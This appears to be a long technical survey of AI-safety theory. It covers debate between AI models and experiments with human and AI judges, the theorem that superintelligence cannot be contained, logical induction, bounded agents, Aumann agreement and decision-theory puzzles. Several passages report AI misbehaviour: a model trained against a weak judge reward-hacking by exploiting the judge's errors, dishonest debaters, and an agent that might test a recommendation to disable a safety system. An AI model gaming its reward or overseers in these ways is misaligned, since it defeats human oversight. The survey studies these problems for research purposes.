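| Prover-estimator debate | Limited for a dishonest prover, more for the estimator | Stable, with subclaims that the prover can answer |
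| Single system with spot checks | Polynomial for the honest system | Correct even if a few judgements are wrong |

### Experiments with imperfect judges

The theorems assume that debaters play well and judges make no systematic mistakes. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate with 507 people, on little-known scientific and technological topics. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for a true statement and another for a false one, with three turns each of up to 100 words. The judges' accuracy rose from 41.3 percent before the debate to 57.6 percent after it. When judges questioned a single AI adviser instead, their accuracy did not improve.

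The starting figure is low because the experiment deliberately included many people with a false belief about the topic. Even so, 57.6 percent is not much better than a coin toss. Results with AI judges were mixed. In one setting, GPT-5.2 improved from 85 to 90 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85 to 79, possibly by chance. Nobody had trained the debaters to win debates, so the experiment is weak evidence about optimal play.

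Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) did train the debaters in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. Their model solved mathematics problems, and a weaker model judged whether each answer was right. When the model trained without an opponent, it learned to exploit the judge's errors, a form of reward hacking, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. Adding a critic that attacked each solution kept accuracy near its peak for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7 percent with the critic and 72.6 percent without it, compared with 77.3 percent for a model trained on the true answers.

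In early trials, however, the critic won almost every debate because the judge favoured long critiques. It must often have beaten correct solutions, so with this judge, lying was no harder than refuting a lie. Kenton and colleagues solved the problem by limiting critiques to 150 words, although this kept the critic from explaining some points fully. The experiment is encouraging for debate as a training method, but it used a single critique rather than the recursive protocols in the theorems. It also shows that a biased judge can be as serious a problem as debaters with limited computing power.

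### The proof that nobody can contain a superintelligence

The undecidability result starts from the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program will stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this correctly in every case. If one could, someone could write a second program that uses the first to predict whether the second will stop, and then does the opposite, which would make the prediction wrong.

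*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; published in a journal in 2021) applies this to harm. Given any program P that is isolated from the outside world, we can build a new program that first runs P and then carries out an instruction that harms people. The new program does harm if and only if P stops. A checker that could always recognize harmful programs would therefore solve the halting problem, so no such checker exists.

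For example, P might search for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and stop if it finds one. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists, so anyone who could tell whether the combined program is harmful would also know whether the conjecture is true.

The paper defines containment as preventing a superintelligent machine from acting when it would do harm and allowing it to act otherwise. If the machine can simulate any program on any input, as the paper assumes, containment would require the impossible checker. Rice's theorem extends this result to any question about what a program computes. No program can answer such a question correctly for every program, unless the answer is always the same.

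### Programs that designers choose

The proof rules out a checker that gives the right answer about every program, but not one that sometimes answers "don't know". *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) notes that Turing's theorem allows algorithms that answer correctly for some programs. For safety, the checker only has to avoid approving harmful programs. A checker that blocked everything would meet that standard, so a checker's usefulness depends on how many useful programs it can approve.

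Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) accept the theorem in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, but stress that it applies to arbitrary programs. Designers can start with components that have a proven property and combine them only in ways that preserve it, rather than pick an arbitrary program and then check whether it is safe. This yields infinitely many programs with the property, though it leaves out many others.

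Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this reply. They agree that researchers can verify restricted kinds of software, such as train-scheduling systems, but argue that a superintelligence would use a general-purpose programming language and take the state of the world as its input. This is a reasonable doubt about whether verification will be practical, but it does not follow from the theorem, because people can also write checkable programs in a general-purpose language.

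The paper's own busy beaver example shows the difference. A busy beaver is a program that writes the most symbols before stopping, among programs of a given size. No algorithm can identify busy beavers of every size. In 2016, nobody knew whether about 40 of the programs with five internal states would ever stop. In 2024, an online collaboration settled every five-state case with a computer-checked proof.

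Melo and colleagues also propose that AI systems should always halt. An ordinary neural network halts because it performs a fixed number of operations. Designers can then add a filter that inspects each output and replaces any unacceptable one with a harmless default. But an AI agent runs a network repeatedly, with no fixed end, so the halting problem returns unless the total number of steps is also limited.

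### A program with a time limit

Suppose a program must stop after T steps. A checker can learn whether the program carries out a harmful instruction on a particular input by watching an isolated copy run for T steps. If the program reads at most one bit per step, it reads at most T bits, so the checker can cover every input by trying at most 2ᵀ cases. The checker always finishes with the right answer, so whether the program ever carries out a harmful instruction is decidable.

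Checking every case may still require far too much computation. Ten characters of text are 80 bits, which gives about 10²⁴ possible inputs. A machine that tested a billion billion of them per second would finish in two weeks. Forty characters are 320 bits, which gives about 10⁹⁶ inputs, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Melo and colleagues suggest keeping the number of cases near 2⁸⁰ rather than 2¹'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰, the number of possible states of a computer with one megabit of memory.

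Checkers can often do better by using a program's structure. Many neural networks, for instance, divide their inputs into regions and apply one simple formula in each, so a checker can examine regions instead of individual inputs. But no shortcut works for every program, because Turing's argument also works with a time limit. Suppose a checker could always predict in well under T steps whether a program will do harm within T steps. A program could then run the checker on its own code and do the opposite of what the checker predicts, all within T steps. So a checker that is right about every program must sometimes take about as long as running the program would.

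*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI*, a 2026 paper, uses Turing's theorem and Gödel's incompleteness theorems to argue that any sufficiently expressive AI system will behave unpredictably. If the system has a time limit, it is always possible to find out what it will do, though this may require running it.

The calculation also assumes that harm is easy to recognize. The proof by Alfonseca and colleagues represents harm as a single labelled instruction. The harm done by a real plan or piece of advice depends on how people and things respond to it, and simulating the program alone would not show that. Melo and colleagues say that the main practical difficulty with their filter is defining what it should accept.

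### What was left of each result

When the debaters have limited computation, the judge still needs to check very little, but debate is no longer guaranteed to reach answers far beyond anything the debaters could justify. To recover a guarantee, researchers had to design new protocols and add conditions on the argument. These conditions are more realistic than unlimited computing power, but it is hard to know whether an argument about a real plan meets them.

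The undecidability theorem does not hold for programs with a time limit, because they can be checked in principle. Its method of proof still works, and gives a lower bound on the computation needed by any checker that handles every program. This bound is a serious obstacle for someone who has to approve whatever software arrives. It matters much less to designers who can choose what to build and can reject a program because it is too hard to check.

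Debate could supply the judgement that Melo and colleagues' filter needs. Irving and colleagues suggest holding a separate debate about each action when training a system that acts in the world. Judging one proposed action takes far less computation than testing a program on every possible input, but the verdict applies only to that action.

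## Logical omniscience

Logical omniscience is the assumption that an agent knows everything that follows from what it knows. Theorists seldom state it as a separate premise because the ordinary laws of probability already imply it. An agent with limited computing power, however, can know the rules of arithmetic without knowing all their consequences.

Mathematicians often become more confident in a conjecture before anyone has proved it. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) write in *Logical Induction* that Yitang Zhang's proof of a bound on the gaps between primes tempted them to raise their confidence in the twin prime conjecture (that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2). The laws of probability, however, require an agent to be certain from the start of anything that can be proved.

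The laws of probability require that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Garrabrant and colleagues apply this to the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. In logic, an "if" statement with a true conclusion is true, so if the digit is a 7, then 1 + 1 = 2 implies that it is. An agent must then be as sure of the digit as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. If the digit is not a 7, the same reasoning gives the claim a probability of 0. A sensible estimate for someone who has not calculated the digit is 10 percent, but the laws rule it out in both cases.

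The usual argument for these laws is that anyone who breaks them will accept a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. This argument is too strong for agents that have to calculate. Suppose an agent sells a ticket for 10 cents that pays $1 if the digit is a 7, and the digit is a 7. A bookie who has done the calculation makes a guaranteed profit, though the agent's only fault is not having done the calculation. In 1967 the philosopher Ian Hacking proposed applying the rule about A and B only after the agent has proved that A implies B. This is more realistic, but it leaves open what the probability should be before the proof.

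No computer could be logically omniscient about arithmetic, even with unlimited time, whereas Shannon's perfect chess program would work on a large enough one. If a program could assign probabilities to sentences in line with the laws of probability, it could sort all sentences of arithmetic into two piles, with every provable sentence in one and every disprovable sentence in the other. Logicians have shown that no program can do this. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) proves the stronger result that if an agent is certain of every arithmetical truth, including the unprovable ones, no formula of arithmetic can define its probabilities. If the agent has to be certain only of what is provable, a formula can define them, but no program can compute them.

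### Two choices that defeat the ideal theory

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) describes a bet on the 10¹⁰⁰th binary digit of π. An agent can take either a sure 0.6 or the value of the digit, which is 0 or 1. Standard decision theory recommends calculating the digit, then taking it if it is 1 and taking the 0.6 otherwise. But nobody knows how to guess the nth digit better than chance in fewer than about n steps, and a machine that did a billion billion steps per second would need 10⁸² seconds for 10¹⁰⁰ of them. Any real agent should take the 0.6, since an unpredictable digit is worth 0.5 on average. The standard theory cannot recommend this because it does not allow the agent to be uncertain about the digit.

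In their other example, the Simplified Adversarial Offer, a deterministic agent cannot both know every logical truth and always take the better option. Option a₀ pays ½. Option a₁ pays 1 if the agent's program chooses a₀ in this decision, and 0 otherwise. A deterministic agent that knows every logical truth knows what its own program does, so it knows which option it will choose. If it will choose a₀, it knows that a₁ pays 1, so it should choose a₁ instead. If it will choose a₁, it knows that a₁ pays 0, so it should choose a₀.

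Oesterheld and colleagues acknowledge that the offer is artificial. But whenever two agents try to predict each other, each one's best choice depends on what the other expects it to do, and one may gain by doing something the other doesn't expect.

### Beliefs as market prices

FairBot, the program that cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will, makes only a crude distinction between statements it has proved within its limit and statements it has not. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, presents logical induction as a way to give unproved statements something like probabilities while the search for a proof continues.

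Garrabrant and colleagues treat an agent's probabilities as prices in a market. Each sentence has a share that is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 60 cents means a probability of 60 percent. A theorem prover slowly adds to a list of proved sentences. Traders are programs that buy and sell at each day's prices, and the time a trader needs on day n can grow no faster than a fixed power of n. A trader exploits the market if the possible value of its holdings grows without limit while its possible losses stay bounded. The possible values and losses are those under any assignment of true and false to sentences that is consistent with what the prover has found so far. A logical inductor is a computable sequence of prices that no such trader can exploit.

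Logical induction weakens the ban on Dutch books by restricting the bookie to efficient methods. Someone who has done a long calculation can still win a dollar from the market, but no efficient method can keep winning indefinitely. Suppose the market always charges 5 cents for a share that pays $1 if the nth digit of π is a 7. A trader who buys one share on each of a thousand digits pays $50 and collects about $100, because about one digit in ten is a 7. A logical inductor therefore cannot keep the price at 5 cents. At 10 cents, a trader could profit only by finding an efficient way to tell which digits are 7s.

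The proof that logical inductors exist is an algorithm for setting the prices. It gives each trader a budget and merges the traders into one firm, built so that the firm would exploit the market if any efficient trader could. Each day the algorithm looks for prices at which the firm has no profitable trade. If the firm would buy a share below 80 cents and sell it above, the price is 80 cents. If it would buy at any price, the price is $1, the most a share can pay. Because the firm's orders must change continuously as prices change, a standard theorem about continuous functions guarantees that suitable prices exist for all sentences at once. The algorithm finds them only approximately, so the firm might gain up to 50 cents on the first day, 25 on the second, 12.5 on the third and so on. Its total gain never exceeds $1, so no efficient trader can exploit the market.

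### What logical induction recovers

Many features of ideal belief follow from this one condition, usually because a trader could profit if the feature were missing. The price of each sentence converges, since otherwise a trader could repeatedly buy low and sell high. The limiting prices obey the laws of probability, a property called coherence in the limit. Sentences that the axioms can neither prove nor disprove have limiting prices strictly between $0 and $1.

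The prices also reflect patterns long before the prover confirms them. Suppose a program never outputs a number above 10, and the axioms prove this separately for every input. As n grows, the day-n price of "its output on input n is at most 10" approaches $1, even if running the program on that input would take far longer than n days. The same holds for any list of theorems that an efficient program can generate. In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy learning to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough of them.

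The same holds for the halting problem, which no program can solve in every case. If an efficient program lists programs that run forever, the market learns to assign a low probability to their stopping within any computable time limit, though it may never rule out that they stop eventually.

Self-reference causes no contradiction either. For each day n, there is a sentence that is true exactly if its own price on day n is below 80 cents. This resembles the Simplified Adversarial Offer, because confidence in the sentence makes it false and doubt makes it true. Over time the price approaches 80 cents, so closely that no efficient trader can tell whether it will be above or below.

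Logical inductors also have a form of self-trust. Roughly, a sentence's current price, conditional on its later price being above 95 cents, is at least about 95 cents. Löb's theorem prevents an agent that relies only on proofs from having the corresponding trust in itself. The result for prices is deliberately imprecise about the future price, because anyone who knew tomorrow's exact price for the 80-cent sentence could work out whether the sentence was true, and so should not defer to that price.

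### What is still missing

These guarantees come with no useful bound on how long they take to hold. Garrabrant and colleagues describe their convergence bounds as poor and their algorithm as "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". They also prove that a logical inductor remains one if its prices are changed on finitely many days. An agent could therefore have absurd beliefs for the first billion days and still meet the definition.

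The guarantees also apply to patterns rather than particular sentences. For example, a program can't output both 0 and 1 on input 7, but coherence in the limit would allow an agent to be certain of both outputs until the program finished running. Logical inductors learn to avoid this kind of mistake across a long series of similar pairs of claims, but there is no guarantee of how soon they will get a given pair right.

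The definition's restriction to polynomial-time traders matters less than it might seem. *Logical inductors contain logical inductors over other complexity classes* calls this choice "rather arbitrary" and proves that exponential-time traders also cannot exploit an ordinary logical inductor's prices when those prices are read only on certain widely spaced days.

Nobody appears to have built a fast logical inductor. The closest practical work, *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026), borrows the idea of limited traders. It tests language models against traders that can combine only a few related claims in one bet. Checking for such bets is feasible, but checking whether a large set of beliefs is fully coherent is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

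In models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, these traders could guarantee a profit of up to 0.15 per unit staked. For example, a model that gave a claim a probability of 0.75 and its negation 0.55 would lose 0.15 on a unit split evenly between the two bets. Training against a trader cut the losses on negations about a hundredfold, but in half the runs the model's probabilities became uninformative. A model can avoid these losses by giving ½ to every claim and its negation, so Dragonevskiy added a term that rewards accurate probabilities. Training then succeeded without reducing accuracy on other tasks. At 7 billion parameters, however, much of the measured coherence came from near-total confidence, and the training did nothing to stop the models from stating falsehoods.

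The limitation is built into the approach because a trader that checks only for inconsistency cannot detect a consistent error. A logical inductor eventually corrects such errors about mathematics because the theorem prover settles the bets. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) pursues an alternative in which an agent estimates a mathematical quantity from informal arguments about it. A logical inductor instead relies on whichever prediction methods have done well so far.

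### Choosing without omniscience

Logical induction does not include a rule for choosing actions. An agent could use the resulting prices to calculate each option's expected reward and pick the highest, but a bet on what would happen if the agent took one option is called off if it takes another. If the agent never takes a certain option, no trader ever loses money on an unreasonable price for that option's consequences, and that price might be why the agent never takes it.

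Oesterheld and colleagues avoid this by counting only the rewards an agent actually receives. Their boundedly rational inductive agent faces a series of decisions. In each round it picks an option and estimates its reward, which lies between 0 and 1. It also has a list of hypotheses, which are programs that recommend an option and promise a certain reward for taking it. The agent must satisfy two conditions:

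- It does not overestimate. In the long run, its average estimate is no higher than its average reward.
- If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate in infinitely many rounds, the agent must keep testing it by following its recommendation. Rejecting it is acceptable only if the tests go badly enough that the total reward received, minus the total promised, falls without limit.

In each round t, the agent chooses between a bet on the 2ᵗth binary digit of π and a sure payment xₜ. One hypothesis always recommends the sure payment and promises exactly xₜ. The payment always matches the promise, so the hypothesis's record stays at zero and the agent can reject it only finitely often. Therefore, from some round on, the agent's estimate is at least xₜ.

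Another hypothesis always recommends the digit and promises 0.49. If the agent cannot predict the digits, tests of this hypothesis pay 0.5 on average, so its record keeps improving and the agent's estimate must eventually be at least 0.49 as well. The same argument works for any promise below ½. Since the agent must not overestimate, it has to earn, on average, the larger of ½ and xₜ. It can do this only by taking the sure payment when it is above ½ and the digit when it is below, with exceptions that become vanishingly rare. If the sure payment alternates between 0.6 and 0.4, this earns 0.55 per round, compared with 0.5 for always making the same choice.

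In the Simplified Adversarial Offer, one hypothesis recommends a₀ and promises ½, and this promise always comes true. The agent's estimate must therefore eventually be at least ½, and its average reward must match that estimate. Since a₁ gives a reward of 0 whenever the agent takes it, the agent has to choose a₀ almost always. A hypothesis that recommends a₁ and promises 1 fails every test. The contradiction disappears because the agent never has to accept that a₁ would have given 1.

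To show that such agents are possible, Oesterheld and colleagues construct one that holds an auction in every round. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to the amount of money it has. The winner makes the decision, pays its bid and receives the actual reward, so a hypothesis that promises too much runs out of money. Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance, whose total grows without limit over time, so it can try again. The agent needs only slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it considers, and they prove that the same amount would not be enough.

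Small allowances can make learning very slow. In the paper's example, hypothesis number i receives 1/(n × i²) in round n. The allowances total about 24 over the first million rounds, so the agent's average overestimate in that time is at most 0.000024. But if a reliable hypothesis promises 0.5 and hypothesis number 1,000 can earn 0.9, number 1,000 would need about 10²¹⁷'⁰⁰⁰ rounds to save enough to outbid the reliable one. If the allowances shrank in proportion to 1/√n instead, it would need about 60 billion rounds, but the limit on the average overestimate in the first million would rise to 0.0033.

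The conditions also permit any behaviour in a single choice. An agent that meets them may bet foolishly on the 10¹⁰⁰th binary digit of π if that is its first decision. This is because the digit considered alone is either 0 or 1, and 0.5 is a good estimate only because guesses about similar digits do no better. An agent can discover this only from a series of bets. Oesterheld and colleagues say that no theory could specify the best way for an agent to use, for example, ten hours of computing on any problem it might meet.

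Learning by repeated testing is a serious restriction for AI safety. Testing a hypothesis means doing what it recommends, and the agent has to keep testing any hypothesis that keeps predicting higher reward. This is harmless with digits of π, but not if a hypothesis recommends disabling a safety system. The theory also covers only agents that try to maximize the current round's reward, so it does not account for tests that might ruin all later rounds.

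### Agreement between ideal reasoners

Some theorems about ideal reasoners weaken much less than others when the reasoners are made more realistic. In 1976 the economist Robert Aumann proved that two Bayesian agents with the same prior cannot agree to disagree. If both know each other's probability for some claim, know that they both know it, and so on, then the two probabilities must be equal, even if neither agent knows what evidence the other has.

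They can reach agreement by repeatedly announcing their probabilities. Suppose someone draws a card numbered from 1 to 9. Alice learns only whether the number is in 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9, and Bob learns only whether it is in 1–4, in 5–8 or equal to 9. They want the probability that it is 3 or 4, and the card is in fact a 1. Alice says one third and Bob says one half. Everyone can infer from his answer that the number is at most 4. Alice already knew that, so she says one third again. If the card had been a 4, she would now have known it and said one. Bob therefore rules out 4, and his probability falls to one third.

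The theorem assumes that the agents can talk for as long as necessary and calculate perfectly. *The Complexity of Agreement* (Aaronson, 2005) shows that two agents need at most on the order of 1/(δε²) messages to agree to within ε with probability at least 1 − δ, and that two-bit messages are enough. Agreement to within 0.1 with 95 percent probability takes at most about 2,000 messages, however much each agent knows. Aaronson had expected limits on conversation to explain why honest, rational people disagree, but the result was the opposite.

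The reason is that disagreement makes messages informative. The average of the square of an agent's estimate, taken over all possible situations, rises as the agent learns more but can never exceed 1, because the estimates lie between 0 and 1. While the agents' estimates still have at least a probability δ of differing by more than ε, each message raises this average by at least about δε², which can happen at most about 1/(δε²) times.

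The calculations are harder. Aaronson assumes that each agent can evaluate the quantity in question for any given situation and can draw random examples of what either agent might know at the start. The agents add random noise to their messages because a tiny difference in an estimate could otherwise change a message completely. They can then imitate ideal Bayesians so well that even an observer with unlimited computing power could hardly distinguish the two. The computation required does not depend on how much the agents know, but it is exponential in 1/(δ³ε⁶), which makes the exponent about 8 billion in the example above. The result therefore holds with an explicit bound on the conversation and, in principle, with limits on computation, though Aaronson calls the procedure "still not practical".

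Agreement also doesn't guarantee accuracy, since two agents that ignore their evidence and both say one half agree immediately. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) lists as an open question when the estimate agents agree on is close to correct. The amount of communication needed can also depend on what the agents are trying to agree about. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024) extends bounds like Aaronson's to agents that estimate several quantities at once. In contrast, *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026) shows that agents who exchange opinions about the best action may need arbitrarily many bits, even when the problem itself requires little communication.

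### Agreement as a model of alignment

In *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2025) used this line of work to ask how long people and AI systems would take to agree about what is valuable. In the final version, *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2026), N agents, some human and some AI, must approximately agree on M objectives, such as honesty or privacy. This version drops Aumann's assumption that the agents start with the same prior.

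Agreement takes more messages when the agents don't start with a common prior. They first exchange messages until their beliefs fit some common prior, and then follow a version of Aaronson's method. The first stage takes on the order of N² × D messages for each objective, where D is the number of possible situations. If a situation is described by 100 yes-or-no features, D is about 10³⁰. With a common prior, the number of messages did not depend on D. Nayebi also proves that the dependence on D is unavoidable for one broad class of methods that start by finding a common prior.

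Any method requires at least on the order of M × N² × log(1/ε) bits in some cases, where M is the number of objectives, N is the number of agents and ε is the error. Nayebi concludes that encoding all human values is intractable, but the bound supports this only if the list of values is enormous. For two agents, 1,000 objectives and an error of 0.01, the formula gives about 27,000 bits, or about three kilobytes, ignoring an unspecified constant.

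Reaching agreement takes far more computation when agents have limited computing power. Nayebi calculates that two such agents with a common prior, one objective and very loose standards of agreement would need a number of steps with about 19 trillion digits. This is an upper bound for one method, so it does not show that every method is this slow. Nayebi's lower bound for limited agents covers only methods that rely on random sampling. With these methods, two agents whose beliefs differ only about a one-in-a-billion event will need on the order of a billion samples to notice the difference.

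From this, Nayebi concludes that "reward hacking is globally inevitable". The theorem shows that sampling can miss rare situations in which the agents disagree. But reward hacking also requires the AI system to end up in those situations and exploit them, which the theorem does not address. The practical advice, which does not depend on inevitability, is that developers should agree on a small set of values and concentrate their checks on the situations where mistakes would be most dangerous, instead of sampling everything evenly.

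In the discussion of *From barriers to alignment to the first formal corrigibility*, Nayebi's summary of this research, a commenter asked whether pretraining already supplies most of the information needed, since a language model learns a great deal about human values from text. Nayebi replied that the lower bound applies wherever the bits come from. The commenter accepted this but pointed out that 30 trillion tokens of training text contain about 10¹⁵ bits, more than the network can store, and that some bits are much easier to obtain than others. The theorem counts the bits that agents must exchange but not how hard each one is to obtain, so it cannot show how much effort alignment will take for a model that has already read so much.

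## Exact determinism and perfect prediction

Theorists often assume that an agent is a deterministic program, that its world is deterministic, and that someone can predict its choices with certainty. These are separate assumptions. A warehouse robot can follow a fixed rule even if its warning light fails at random. A program that chooses by the 10¹⁰⁰th binary digit of π is deterministic, but nobody can predict what it will do. Most people can predict almost perfectly whether a friend will take $10 or $5, whether or not brains are deterministic.

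Some conclusions therefore barely change when more realistic assumptions replace exact determinism and perfect prediction. Some contradictions disappear once a program can randomize or a belief can be slightly wrong, but other problems remain even with both changes.

### Newcomb's problem with an unreliable predictor

In Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, an agent faces an open box holding $1,000 and a closed box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take only the closed box or both boxes. A predictor has already put the million in the closed box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and has left it empty if it expected the agent to take both.

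Evidential decision theory evaluates an action by what the agent should expect on learning that it has taken that action. Let p be the probability that the predictor is right, whichever choice the agent makes. Taking one box then has an expected value of 1,000,000p, and taking both has an expected value of 1,000,000(1 − p) + 1,000. One box is better when

1,000,000p > 1,000,000(1 − p) + 1,000,

which simplifies to 2,000,000p > 1,001,000, or p > 0.5005.

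| Predictor's accuracy | One box | Both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| 50.05% | $500,500 | $500,500 |
| 60% | $600,000 | $401,000 |
| 100% | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

Causal decision theory evaluates an action only by what it causes, and the agent's choice cannot change what is already in the closed box. If that box holds the million with probability q, the expected value of taking it alone is 1,000,000q, and the expected value of taking both boxes is 1,000,000q + 1,000. Taking both is better by $1,000 for every value of q, so the theory recommends it even if the predictor is perfect.

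The two theories therefore disagree about a predictor that is right 60 percent of the time as well as a perfect one. The threshold is so low only because the prizes are so unequal. If the open box held $500,000, evidential reasoning would favour taking one box only above 75 percent accuracy. The predictor must also be able to distinguish agents who take one box from agents who take both. A predictor that always expects the agent to take one box is right about everyone who does so, but the closed box is then full either way, and taking both pays $1,000 more.

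Randomness in the agent matters here only if it makes the predictor less accurate. A predictor can still be right 90 percent of the time about an agent that picks up the wrong box one time in ten. If the agent decides by tossing a fair coin, no predictor can be right more than 50 percent of the time, which is below the threshold.

The same calculation applies to copies in a prisoner's dilemma. A single random step invalidates the proof that identical programs make the same choice, but the copies may still do so with some probability p. With Critch's payoffs (2 points each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 3 and 0 if only one defects), an evidential reasoner expects 2p points from cooperating and 3 − 2p from defecting. It should therefore still cooperate if p is above 75 percent, even though the proof no longer holds.

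### A program that does the opposite

Exactness matters much more in Matching Pennies, a game where two players each choose heads or tails. The first player wins if the choices match; otherwise the second wins. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) supposes that both players are deterministic programs with unlimited computing power and each other's source code. If each could predict the other, no pair of choices would be consistent, because the loser would have foreseen the loss and switched.

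Giving the players an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary program can, does not automatically make perfect prediction possible. An oracle for the halting problem can predict ordinary programs, but it cannot in general predict programs that consult the same oracle. For example, any deterministic oracle gives the wrong answer to a program that asks whether it will output 1, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no.

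Fallenstein and colleagues define a reflective oracle, which takes a program and a number p. It answers yes if the program outputs 1 with probability above p, and no if that probability is below p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

Suppose the contrary program asks the oracle whether its probability of outputting 1 is above one half, and the oracle answers yes half the time. The program then outputs 1 half the time, so its probability is exactly one half and the oracle may randomize. No other frequency works. If the oracle answered yes 60 percent of the time, for example, the program would output 1 only 40 percent of the time, and the oracle should always have answered no. If the threshold were 0.7 instead of one half, the oracle would have to answer yes 30 percent of the time.

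In this case, a small margin of error could not replace randomness, because a deterministic oracle that answered yes would put the probability at one half or higher when it was actually zero.

Fallenstein and colleagues use a fixed-point theorem to prove that some oracle handles every such program at once. The theorem guarantees that certain rules for revising a set of answers leave at least one set unchanged. The proof also covers programs that might never stop. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) explains that the oracle assigns the missing probability in these cases. If a program outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.2 and otherwise runs forever, the oracle can treat its probability of outputting 1 as any fixed number from 0.3 to 0.8, and its answers need not show whether the program will stop.

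An agent can use the oracle to choose between two actions without simulating anyone. It scales the utilities to lie between 0 and 1 and defines a program that outputs 1 with probability ½ + ½(utility of action 1 − utility of action 0). If action 1 has utility 0.6 and action 0 has utility 0.8, this probability is 0.4. The oracle answers that it is below one half, so the agent takes action 0. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that agents who choose this way always play a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player could do better by changing only their own strategy. In Matching Pennies, each plays heads half the time. Game theorists ordinarily assume that players can randomize, but here the randomness comes from the oracle.

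The result removes a contradiction but does not make the agents realistic, because no ordinary program can act as a reflective oracle. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) shows, however, that some reflective oracles are limit-computable. A program can produce estimates that approach the oracle's answers, but it cannot compute how close the latest estimate is.

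All the players must also consult the same oracle. In a game with two equilibria, such as everyone driving on the left or everyone driving on the right, the oracle's answers already determine which one they play. Real agents would have to coordinate some other way. With a shared oracle, though, theorists can define a version of AIXI that reasons about other agents like itself.

### Truth with a very small error

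Alfred Tarski proved in 1936 that a sufficiently expressive language cannot define truth for its own sentences. If it could, it would contain the sentence "This sentence is not true", which would be true exactly when it was not true. Logicians usually respond by discussing the truth of one language's sentences in another language, or by treating some sentences as neither true nor false.

Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and two colleagues tried probabilities instead. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) describes their result as a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem. They wanted a function P that assigns probabilities to sentences, including sentences about P itself. Ideally, P would assign a sentence φ a probability between a and b exactly when P was certain of having done so:

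a < P(φ) < b ⇔ P(a < P('φ') < b) = 1

The quotation marks show that φ is mentioned inside another sentence. *Walkthrough of "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic"* shows why this requirement is too strong. Let G be the sentence "P gives G a probability below 1". If P(G) is below 1, then by the requirement P assigns probability 1 to that fact. That fact is G, so P(G) is 1. If P(G) is 1, then P assigns probability 1 to the claim that P(G) is below 1, so by the requirement P(G) is below 1. Both cases lead to a contradiction.

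Christiano and colleagues therefore kept only the left-to-right half of the requirement and proved that some P satisfies it. Such a P assigns probability 1 to G. It assigns probability 1 to the false claim that P(G) is below 1, but also to the claims that P(G) is above 0.999, above 0.999999, and so on. Its error about P(G) is therefore smaller than any positive number. They concluded that Tarski's result is partly a side effect of requiring complete certainty, which does not allow even the smallest error.

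P is a fixed function, whereas the reflective oracle randomizes. The contradiction disappears because P need only represent its own values approximately. Both existence proofs use the same kind of fixed-point theorem, which gives no practical way to calculate the oracle's answers or P.

P also cannot assign probability 1 to the general statement that it meets the weaker requirement, since that would bring back a contradiction. *Axioms for typefree subjective probability* (2022) finds a similar limit for the principle that if a sentence has probability 1, then the statement that it does also has probability 1. Adding this principle as an axiom to a small set of basic rules makes them inconsistent, although it might still hold for particular probability functions. Allowing a very small error lets a reasoner have accurate beliefs about individual probabilities, but not complete confidence in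 its own reliability.

### The five-and-ten problem

Knowing too much about itself can also cause problems for an agent. In the five-and-ten problem, an agent chooses between a $5 bill and a $10 bill and wants as much money as possible. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that knows its own source code and searches for a proof of what each choice would bring. It takes the $5 bill if it finds a proof that doing so gives more money than taking the $10 bill, and otherwise takes the $10 bill.

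If the search is long enough, the agent always takes the $5. Consider the statement "If I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0." If this statement has a proof, the agent finds it and takes the $5, which makes the first half true. The second half is also true in logic, because its condition is false. So if the statement is provable, it is true. The agent's proof system can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it can prove the statement itself, and the agent finds that proof and takes the $5.

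The statement is true in the logician's sense, but it does not show what would have happened if the agent had taken the 10. Demski and Garrabrant call such an argument a spurious proof. More thinking does not correct the mistake, because the agent's choice makes the proof valid.

An agent that considers shorter proofs first will take the $10 here, since the correct conclusion has a very short proof. But spurious proofs can also be short. If the payoffs come from a complicated program that always gives the same results, the correct proof may become much longer while the spurious one stays short.

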